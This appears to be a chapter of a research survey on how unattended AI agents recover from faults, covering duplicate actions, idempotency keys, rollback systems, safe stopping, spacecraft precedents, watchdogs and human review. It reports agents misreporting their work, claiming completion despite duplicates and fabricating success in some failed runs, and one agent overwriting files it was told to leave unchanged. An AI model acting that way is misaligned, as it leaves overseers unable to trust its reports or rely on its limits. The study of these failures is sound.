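Sah and colleagues measured this in simulated business systems. Their main experiment paired each normal run with a run of the same task in which a service carried out the agent's request but the reply never arrived. They ran 2,880 pairs across 12 workflows and three recovery methods, using two small, old models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

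The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When they succeeded in a normal run, they completed the corresponding faulty run only 47% of the time. Naive retry, which repeated a failed call up to three times, caused duplicates in 53% of its trials (512 of 960). The retry rule was part of the experiment, so this figure reflects the rule more than the models' judgement. Newer commercial models did no better overall under the same rule, with duplicates in 66% of trials for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

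Adding idempotency keys reduced the duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%, because the services in just three of the 12 workflows recognised the keys. Keys eliminated duplicates in those three. Five other workflows had no protection, and every trial of them produced a duplicate with or without keys. A database rule against duplicate entries protected another workflow even under naive retry.

The overall advantage of keys was statistically uncertain because there were so few workflows, but a follow-up experiment gives clearer evidence. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 workflows recognise keys, the two commercial models recovered in 97% of the trials where they had succeeded normally, up from 33%, and the duplicates disappeared.

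Idempotency keys did not help when a fault interrupted a job halfway through. In four workflows that each required several changes, no trial recovered with naive retry or with a separate key for each call. Checking the state before retrying worked in 26% of trials, and every success came from one workflow, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only needed to direct traffic to it. In a workflow that used git, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked later commands, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. An agent needs a way to detect a half-finished job, as well as permission and a procedure to repair it.

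### What stronger models get right

Li let nine recent models choose how to respond to an error, across 25,930 runs in simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and software deployment. Li instructed the agents to perform each action exactly once.

When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models did so in 18%. When the original request was still in progress, the same checks misled the strong models, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. This rate varied by model, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the strong models caused duplicates in 74% of runs. Because the agent then sees an ordinary success and has no reason to investigate, only a key on the original request can help.

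A list of past actions that updates slowly can be worse than no list. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, and only 13% of those they couldn't look up. They relied on the list when they had one, even if it was out of date, but without one they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. If late requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. If delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait raised that share only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them automatically, 94% of runs produced exactly one action, and the average run took a minute and a half.

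Once every simulated service accepted idempotency keys, agents attached one in 98% of runs without help from the harness, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. A company can't make its suppliers support keys, but it can ask which actions accept them before it gives an agent access.

The agents rarely revealed their duplicates. In 90% of the runs that contained one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

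### Keeping the same key

A key prevents duplicates only if the agent sends the same one when it retries. In Li's tests of late requests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first request that had no key, and 68% of them caused a duplicate. In the remaining two, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

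The harness can create the keys instead. Sah and colleagues calculated each key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so identical requests always had the same key. But if the model changes one word in the description of a payment, this method produces a new key and the service charges again. And if a customer owes two identical payments, both get the same key and the service takes only one.

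Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies. To survive a crash or a rollback, the harness could work like this:

1. Save the request and its key in a log that a rollback doesn't change.
2. Send the request, and add the reply to the log when it arrives.
3. After a crash or rollback, look for requests without a reply.
4. Send those requests again exactly as saved, with the same keys. If the service doesn't accept keys, find out what happened first.

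The harness should also give the restored agent a record of the actions it has already completed. Otherwise the agent could decide to make the same payment again, and the harness might assign the repeat payment a new key.

The log has to record the intended action separately from the request. If the model generates a payment request labeled "December renewal" before a crash and one labeled "renewal for December" afterwards, software or a person must determine that both are for the same payment. A stable invoice number makes this easy, but many of an agent's actions, such as emailing a customer, have no such number.

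### Why a restored agent can repeat its mistake

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, bad information had already reached a state that the agents shared, which restoring one agent wouldn't have corrected. These judgements weren't tested, but they show why restoring a checkpoint isn't always enough.

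In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, restoring a checkpoint from step 10 would have brought back the agent's belief that it was in the repository, and it would have kept writing pages in the wrong place. Restoring one from step 1 would have removed that belief, but the agent might then have run the same command, again seen no output and drawn the same conclusion.

Restoring an agent to an earlier step doesn't help if its task was wrong from the start. When a CaptainAgent manager garbled the question it gave an expert, restoring the expert to its first step would have restored the garbled question too.

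A useful restore therefore has to change something, for example by giving the agent a note about what went wrong, a corrected instruction or the result of a new check. The harness also has to choose a checkpoint from before the fault, which is difficult when the first visible sign comes many steps later.

### Recovery systems from 2026

Several research groups have built recovery into the software around the model. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds messages and other outward actions in a queue until software has checked the task as a whole. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's record together with its files so that both can return to the same point. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for local files and running programs, and also records how to reverse changes to outside services. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators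 for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that diagnoses a fault and picks a matching remedy.

| System | Main mechanism | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Holds outward actions until checked | Stopped 45 of 45 harmful workflows in time | Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 |
| AgentRewind | Restores record and files together | Completed 87.8% of tasks | 62.2% when the agent just continued |
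| Planarian | Restores local state and reverses recorded outside changes | Added 3% to the running time of database tasks | The same tasks without recovery |
| Self-healing orchestrator | Matches the remedy to the fault | Completed 98.8% of tasks | 94.5% with retry only, 93.8% with full replanning |

The tests differ too much for these results to rank the systems.

### Holding actions back

Cordon delays outside actions so that they won't need to be undone. Chen et al. describe an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon records which results went into the message, holds the message in a queue and checks the whole chain of steps before sending anything. It also makes file changes in a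 separate copy, which it can discard if the check fails.

The 45 harmful workflows came from five kinds of risk that Chen and colleagues chose themselves, such as deleting many files at once. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon's rules worked on the risks they were written for, but not how Cordon would handle an unfamiliar one.

Cordon's results for restoring files are easier to generalise. In all 15 trials, which covered five scripted mistakes, it restored the files well enough for work to continue. An ordinary git restore ignores files that git doesn't track, so it left a median of 73 differences, and work could not continue in any trial. A more thorough git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore file permissions.

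Holding actions back is less useful when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. For example, an agent may need to book a flight before it knows which night to reserve at the hotel. The queue also can't recall a released action. If Cordon crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for a person to resolve.

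### Going back with a lesson learned

AgentRewind lets the agent choose a checkpoint to return to when it thinks it can't make progress. It first writes a short note on what it tried and why that failed. The harness then restores the files and conversation from the checkpoint and adds the note.

In one test, agents had to repair a software library for astronomical images and make a catalogue of image files. Six of the image files were deliberately broken and had to be left unchanged. One agent, which could only continue from where it was, ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote the six files. It made broken replacements, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning after every failure, losing its finished repairs each time, and didn't complete the task in 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake as the first,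 went back to just before it ran the program, and used the right setting on its second try.

The parts of AgentRewind depend on one another:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files did more harm than not rewinding at all. A likely reason is that the agent's record no longer matched the files. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that an agent can't reverse changes to its environment just by revising its decisions, and trains agents to abandon a bad path before the run fails.

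These tests favour recovery in some ways. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a checking program reported the first requirement it had missed, and an unattended agent rarely gets feedback that good. Zhuang and colleagues also built the tasks around work that is hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they didn't design, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it would not have reversed the account renaming in the simulated company or a payment.

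### Reversing changes to outside services

Planarian tries to make some of these outside changes reversible. When an agent changes a database, Planarian saves the old rows and records which rows the change affected, all in the same operation. To roll back, it reverses the recorded changes from last to first and then restores the local files and programs. This is a saga in which the software writes the compensating actions as it goes.

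Planarian rejects any request it can't reverse. This is a sensible default for an unattended agent, but it limits what the agent can do, because the prototype can reverse only database operations. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data at the same time. If someone corrected a customer's address after the agent edited it, restoring the old row could erase the correction.

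Unlike AgentRewind, Planarian keeps the agent's whole conversation and adds a message about the restored state. The agent can then see its whole failed attempt, but the conversation also contains tool results that are no longer true. The two papers use different tasks, so their results don't show which approach is better.

Guo and colleagues report that an agent using Planarian scored 15 times as much in a Mario game and 1.4 times as much in two other games. Some of the gain came from simply saving the game state, which raised scores even when the agent never returned to a saved state, possibly because saving changed the timing of the game.

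### Choosing the right remedy

Babu and Agrawal designed their orchestrator around the observation that no single remedy suits every fault. Waiting and retrying may fix a timeout, but if a document is outdated, the agent has to fetch it again. An invalid tool request needs a corrected argument, and conflicting sources need a cross-check. Starting over with a new plan might fix any of these faults, but it can discard good work.

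The benefit was largest when the system had only one chance to recover. In that case it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for full replanning. The researchers injected faults from a fixed set into 100 tasks with predictable tools, so diagnosis was probably easier than it would be in practice. A rule that retries after a timeout also needs an exception for payments and other actions that aren't safe to repeat.

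### When recovery does harm

An intervention can spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Xiao and colleagues in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. The success rate rose when software decided case by case whether to intervene.

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs. If an intervention rescues a share $r$ of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share $d$ of those that would have succeeded, the new success rate is

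$$s(1-d)+(1-s)r$$

If a recovery system rescues 30% of failing runs ($r=0.3$) and spoils 5% of runs that would have succeeded ($d=0.05$), it raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 82% but lowers another's from 90% to 88.5%. The better agent has more successful runs that an unnecessary intervention can spoil. A team should therefore test a recovery system on healthy runs as well as failed ones.

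Restarting has this problem too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that started over after each failed submission completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for agents that carried on. Automatic retries can be worse, because the harness repeats an action before the model can check anything. In Li's tests, they reduced the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Rollback also creates security risks, since restoring an old state can repeat an action or bring back a permission that somebody has withdrawn.

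A safeguard against duplicate requests can make duplicates more common. Li tested a guard that told the model it would check what had happened before allowing an identical request. When the original request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 12% of runs without the guard but only 3% with it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Neither the guard nor the model could detect the unfinished request. Li suggests that guards should attach keys without comment, or tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to find out.

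## When should an unattended agent stop or call for help?

An agent should stop when continuing is likely to do more harm than waiting. A system can wait without causing a loss only in certain conditions, called safe states.

### When stopping is safe

An agent that only reads documents can stop safely at almost any moment, but one that changes outside systems may leave them in a state that causes damage after it stops. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database table and deletes each old record after copying it. If it stops after 6,000, any program that reads only one of the tables will miss thousands of customers. A better design is to copy all the records first, switch the programs to the new table, and delete the old table later. The agent can then stop safely at any point during the copying.

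Stopping safely is harder when the agent has an open trading position. If an agent buys \$1 million of shares to sell that afternoon and stops before selling them, a 5% fall in the price costs the owner \$50,000. Selling at once could also lose money, so the owner has to decide in advance which risk to take. One option is a standing order with the broker to sell if the price falls too far, which works even if the agent has crashed.

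A safe state for an unattended agent has to meet four conditions:

- It stays safe without any further action by the agent.
- It lasts longer than help takes to arrive. If nobody will respond for 12 hours, two hours of safety isn't enough.
- Something can bring it about even when the agent is stuck.
- A person finds out that the agent has stopped and can take over.

Wang and colleagues note that a safe stop can keep a system safe while preventing it from finishing its work.

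### How spacecraft wait for help

Spacecraft engineers have long faced this problem, since no technician can visit a distant probe and radio contact may last only part of the day. They build in fault protection, which is onboard software and hardware that detects faults and responds without waiting for ground controllers. Its usual last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft suspends its mission, keeps its power and temperature at safe levels, and waits for instructions.

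Entering safe mode can take time away from planned work. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that NASA's Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, entered safe mode on 6 May 1999 and took about a week to recover. The delay, along with preparations for an asteroid encounter, cut the time for an experiment with an autonomous agent from three weeks to one.

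### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

The agent, called Remote Agent, received goals from the ground and worked out the commands itself. It consisted mainly of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. It contained no language model. It took control of the spacecraft on 17 May.

At about 7 am the next day, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when expected. The status data Remote Agent sent to Earth otherwise looked healthy. Two threads of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event from the other. This happened only if the threads ran in a particular order, which had never come up in thousands of chances on the ground.

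If a plan failed, the executive was supposed to abandon it and try to put the spacecraft into a safe state. This fallback didn't help here because the executive itself was stuck. The engine also kept running, which shows that an agent can still affect the world after it stops acting.

The more dependable fallback was outside the agent. A single command from the ground or the spacecraft's fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely. A separate manager program would then cut the agent's communication with the rest of the flight software and stop it. The team first sent low-level commands to diagnose the problem, then ended the experiment.

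Engineers soon wrote a patch but hadn't tested it enough, so the project decided not to upload it. That Friday, the project ran the original software again in a new six-hour scenario, with a procedure ready in case the deadlock came back. It didn't, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. Running software with a known fault on a narrower task can be safer than relying on a rushed patch.

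### Spirit's reboot loop

The Mars rover Spirit's response to a fault kept the fault going. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the trouble to software that managed files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The software kept a record of these files in working memory, and deleting files didn't shrink the record. On 21 January 2004 the record used up the free working memory, and a program that was creating files froze.

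A health monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer. After some further restarts, the rover entered a continuous loop in which the software rebuilt the same oversized record from flash memory, ran out of space and froze again. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reports more than 130 restarts. The restarts cleared the working memory but left the files that caused the problem. Restoring an agent can similarly bring back a false belief.

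The engineers had planned for repeated restarts by putting gaps between them, during which the rover could receive commands. It waited 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, and repeated the pattern. During one of the hour-long gaps, the team got enough data to recognise the restart loop.

The rover also couldn't shut down at night. Its shutdown routine waited, with no time limit, for access to the file system, which the frozen program had locked, so the electronics stayed on and drained the batteries. When power ran low, the fault protection software tried to shut the rover down and failed too. A hardware safeguard on the battery charger board then disconnected the batteries, and the rover turned on again when the sun reached its solar panels.

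The team regained control by ordering the rover into "crippled mode", which made it start without the flash file system and use an empty one in working memory. Hardware processed this command, so it worked even though the main software was failing. The setting was lost whenever the power went off, so the team had to resend the command each morning. Normal operation resumed 11 Martian days later, after the team had erased and rebuilt the flash file system.

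Engineers then changed the software so the rover would enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts. They also gave the shutdown routine a time limit and a second watchdog. Operators agreed to stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes. The rover had been sending readings of its free memory since launch, but nobody had examined those readings before the failure.

Most of these safeguards have a plausible equivalent for an agent:

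| Safeguard on Spirit | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Gaps between restarts | The harness pauses before each automatic restart and accepts instructions meanwhile |
| Crippled mode | The agent restarts without its saved notes and with only basic tools |
| Time limit on shutdown | The harness ends the agent's programs if they don't close within two minutes |
| Hardware that disconnects the batteries | The cloud provider enforces a spending cap |
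| Minimum free memory | The agent starts no new job once its budget covers only the clean-up |

### What agents do after lock-in

Agents rarely give up on their own. In the terminal study, 82% of failed runs carried on after lock-in, the point after which they never got back on course. Zhao and colleagues classified what the agents did next:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
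|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Fabricated success | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. They had noticed that something was wrong but had misdiagnosed the cause, so another repair based on the same diagnosis was unlikely to help, even if it looked sensible.

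### A stopping rule and its cost

Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that continuing a repair beyond the typical successful length rarely helps, and that agents should limit the effort. Stopping every repair after five steps could cut off up to half of the recoveries that would have succeeded, because five is the median.

The study gives only medians, so testing other limits requires an assumption about how the lengths vary. If the chance of a recovery ending is the same at every step, the share still going after $k$ steps is $2^{-k/5}$ for successful recoveries and $2^{-k/12}$ for failed ones. Of the 610 successful runs, 71%, or about 433, recovered from an error. Counting one recovery in each gives these estimates:

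| Limit on a repair | Successful runs abandoned, out of 610 | Steps saved in failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 217 (36%) | 75% |
| 10 steps | 108 (18%) | 56% |
| 15 steps | 54 (9%) | 42% |
| 20 steps | 27 (4%) | 31% |
| 30 steps | 7 (1%) | 18% |

A five-step limit would therefore cut short more than a third of the successful runs. The true loss could be higher, because some runs recover more than once and a few recoveries may take a very long time. Zhao and colleagues also excluded runs that timed out, which may have contained the longest recoveries. They released their annotated runs, so a team could replace the assumed curve with actual recovery lengths.

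How long a repair has run is also a fairly weak sign that it will fail. If we count about 971 failed recoveries (82% of the 1,184 failed runs) alongside the 433 successful ones, the chance of success is 31% at the start and falls to 23% after five steps, 14% after 12 and 8% after 20.

Whether to continue depends on what is at stake as well as on these odds. With a chance $p$ that the repair will still succeed, carrying on is worthwhile while

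$$pV>C+D$$

where $V$ is the value of the finished job, $C$ is the cost of continuing and $D$ is the expected damage. If the job is worth \$50 and continuing costs \$2, an agent that can do no damage should carry on while its chance is above 4%, or for about 29 steps. If it also has a 1% chance of causing \$500 of damage, $D$ is \$5, the threshold rises to 14%, and it should stop after about 12.

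These numbers support using several stages rather than a single cut-off. The harness could require a fresh check of the diagnosis after five steps, restrict the agent after 12 and stop it after 20. The early check takes little work and addresses the most wasteful behaviour. The harness can't observe lock-in, so the count has to start at a visible sign of trouble, such as a failed test. The rule would therefore not have helped the agent that built a website in the wrong folder until step 23.

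### Limits outside the agent

Simple limits work even when nobody has recognised a fault. A step limit ends loops, a time limit catches a single call that never returns, and a spending limit catches an agent that starts expensive jobs. The agent waiting for Alex Turner said 81 times that it was waiting. A rule to call a person after ten replies with no new information would have ended the wait 71 turns earlier.

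A limit that stops the agent immediately could leave a migration half-finished, which is what the limit was supposed to prevent. Two limits are safer. After the soft limit, the agent may only finish or reverse its current job, and at the hard limit, a watchdog stops it. The gap between them should be long enough for the longest clean-up. If that takes 40 minutes, a run with an eight-hour hard limit needs a soft limit at 7 hours 20 minutes.

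The watchdog must work without the agent's cooperation, like the manager program on Deep Space 1, which could have shut down an agent that stopped responding. A company's watchdog might also cancel open orders or release locked files, using ordinary software tested in advance.

The same approach allows permissions to shrink in stages:

| Trigger | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| Five steps on one repair | Everything, after it has checked its diagnosis again |
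| 12 steps, or a soft limit | Finish or reverse the current job, but start nothing new |
| 20 steps, or an unexpected change to an outside system | Read files and report to a person |
| A hard limit | Nothing, because the watchdog revokes its access and stops its programs |

The order matters because removing write access at the second stage would leave a migration half-finished. At the third stage, a person or a tested program has to take over any clean-up the agent hasn't finished. The step counts come from short terminal tasks, so other work would need different counts.

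### How often should an agent call a person?

Many developers have chosen to interrupt their agents often. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Teams accepted less capable agents in exchange for more control. The researchers collected the data between April and November 2025 and warn against treating it as a fixed measure of how common these designs are.

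Short runs can still be useful when nobody is waiting for them. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed could let their agents work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that handles 500 insurance forms in a night, with a few steps for each, can set aside the difficult ones and continue with the rest. An agent with one long task has no other work to move on to, so if it needs approval every ten steps and everyone is asleep, it stops after the first ten and waits until morning.

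*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for human supervision during the run, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch an agent's errors and testers can't list every possible sequence of actions beforehand. That is a good reason to check a destructive command before the agent runs it, but not to check every command. A review is worth its cost $c$ when

$$p\,d\,L>c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and $L$ is the loss the error would cause. For a deletion with $p=1/1{,}000$, $d=0.4$ and $L=\$200{,}000$, a review prevents \$80 of expected loss, well above the \$15 cost of the reviewer's time. For a draft email that is wrong one time in 20 and costs \$10 to correct, a review with the same $d$ prevents 20 cents of expected loss. An agent that asks only before actions like the deletion could work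 through most of the night without interruption.

### How much work would people have to review?

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and a confidence level, and the policy sent low-confidence verdicts to a clinician. If a share $c$ of verdicts skips review and a share $s$ of those is correct, the overall reliability is

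$$R=cs+(1-c)h$$

where $h$ is how often a reviewed case ends up correct. The researchers assumed $h=0.9$ and didn't measure it.

Each system's confidence threshold was set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence levels better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At 1,000 cases a day and ten minutes per review, Sonnet 5 would need about 16 fewer hours of review a day.

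Some models' confidence levels were hardly usable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the policy could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated reliability of 76.2% with review of just 10.9% of cases, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%.

Higher accuracy targets soon removed most of the benefit of automation. With a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. No system could exceed 90% accuracy, because the reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate. The thresholds included a safety margin that increased the amount of review, but removing it would not raise the 90% limit.

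### Reviewers miss plausible mistakes

The assumption that reviewers get 90% of cases right may be too high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

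In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but failed to recognise it.

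A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second group contained six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a stream of routine approvals could make reviewers worse at catching a rare dangerous request.

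The participants worked on short, low-stakes exercises, and professional reviewers might do better. Experience helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the defects and beginners 17%.

To estimate roughly how such reviewers would affect the clinical audits, suppose half of the verdicts sent to them are wrong. If they leave the correct verdicts alone and fix 39% of the wrong ones, about 70% end up correct. Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target, because Chatrath and colleagues calculate that its policy requires reviewers to be right only 68% of the time. GPT-5.4 would miss the target, because its policy requires 81%. An agent that sends fewer cases to people depends less on their accuracy.

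### What a call for help should contain

Current advice is that developers should design and test their review process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to first identify the decision that lets an agent's work affect the outside world, such as a deployment or a message to a customer, and name the person or role that owns it. The team then lists what the reviewer must establish and attaches evidence that could prove each claim wrong, such as a test or a record of the tool's actual output. The agent's explanation doesn't count as evidence unless it makes such a check possible. Reviewers should also record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.

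A good request for approval of the billing program would list the requirement to subtract refunds, show that no test covers it, and let the reviewer run a test for it, instead of just asking "all checks passed, approve?" An agent that stops during a migration should report which records it has moved, whether the system can safely wait, and for how long.

The guide also recommends setting aside time for people to practise handling rare failures. Teams can plant faults to give reviewers that practice and to measure how many they catch. In the Python study, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks, but participants checked about as often in both rounds and were better in the second at recognising defects that their checks exposed.
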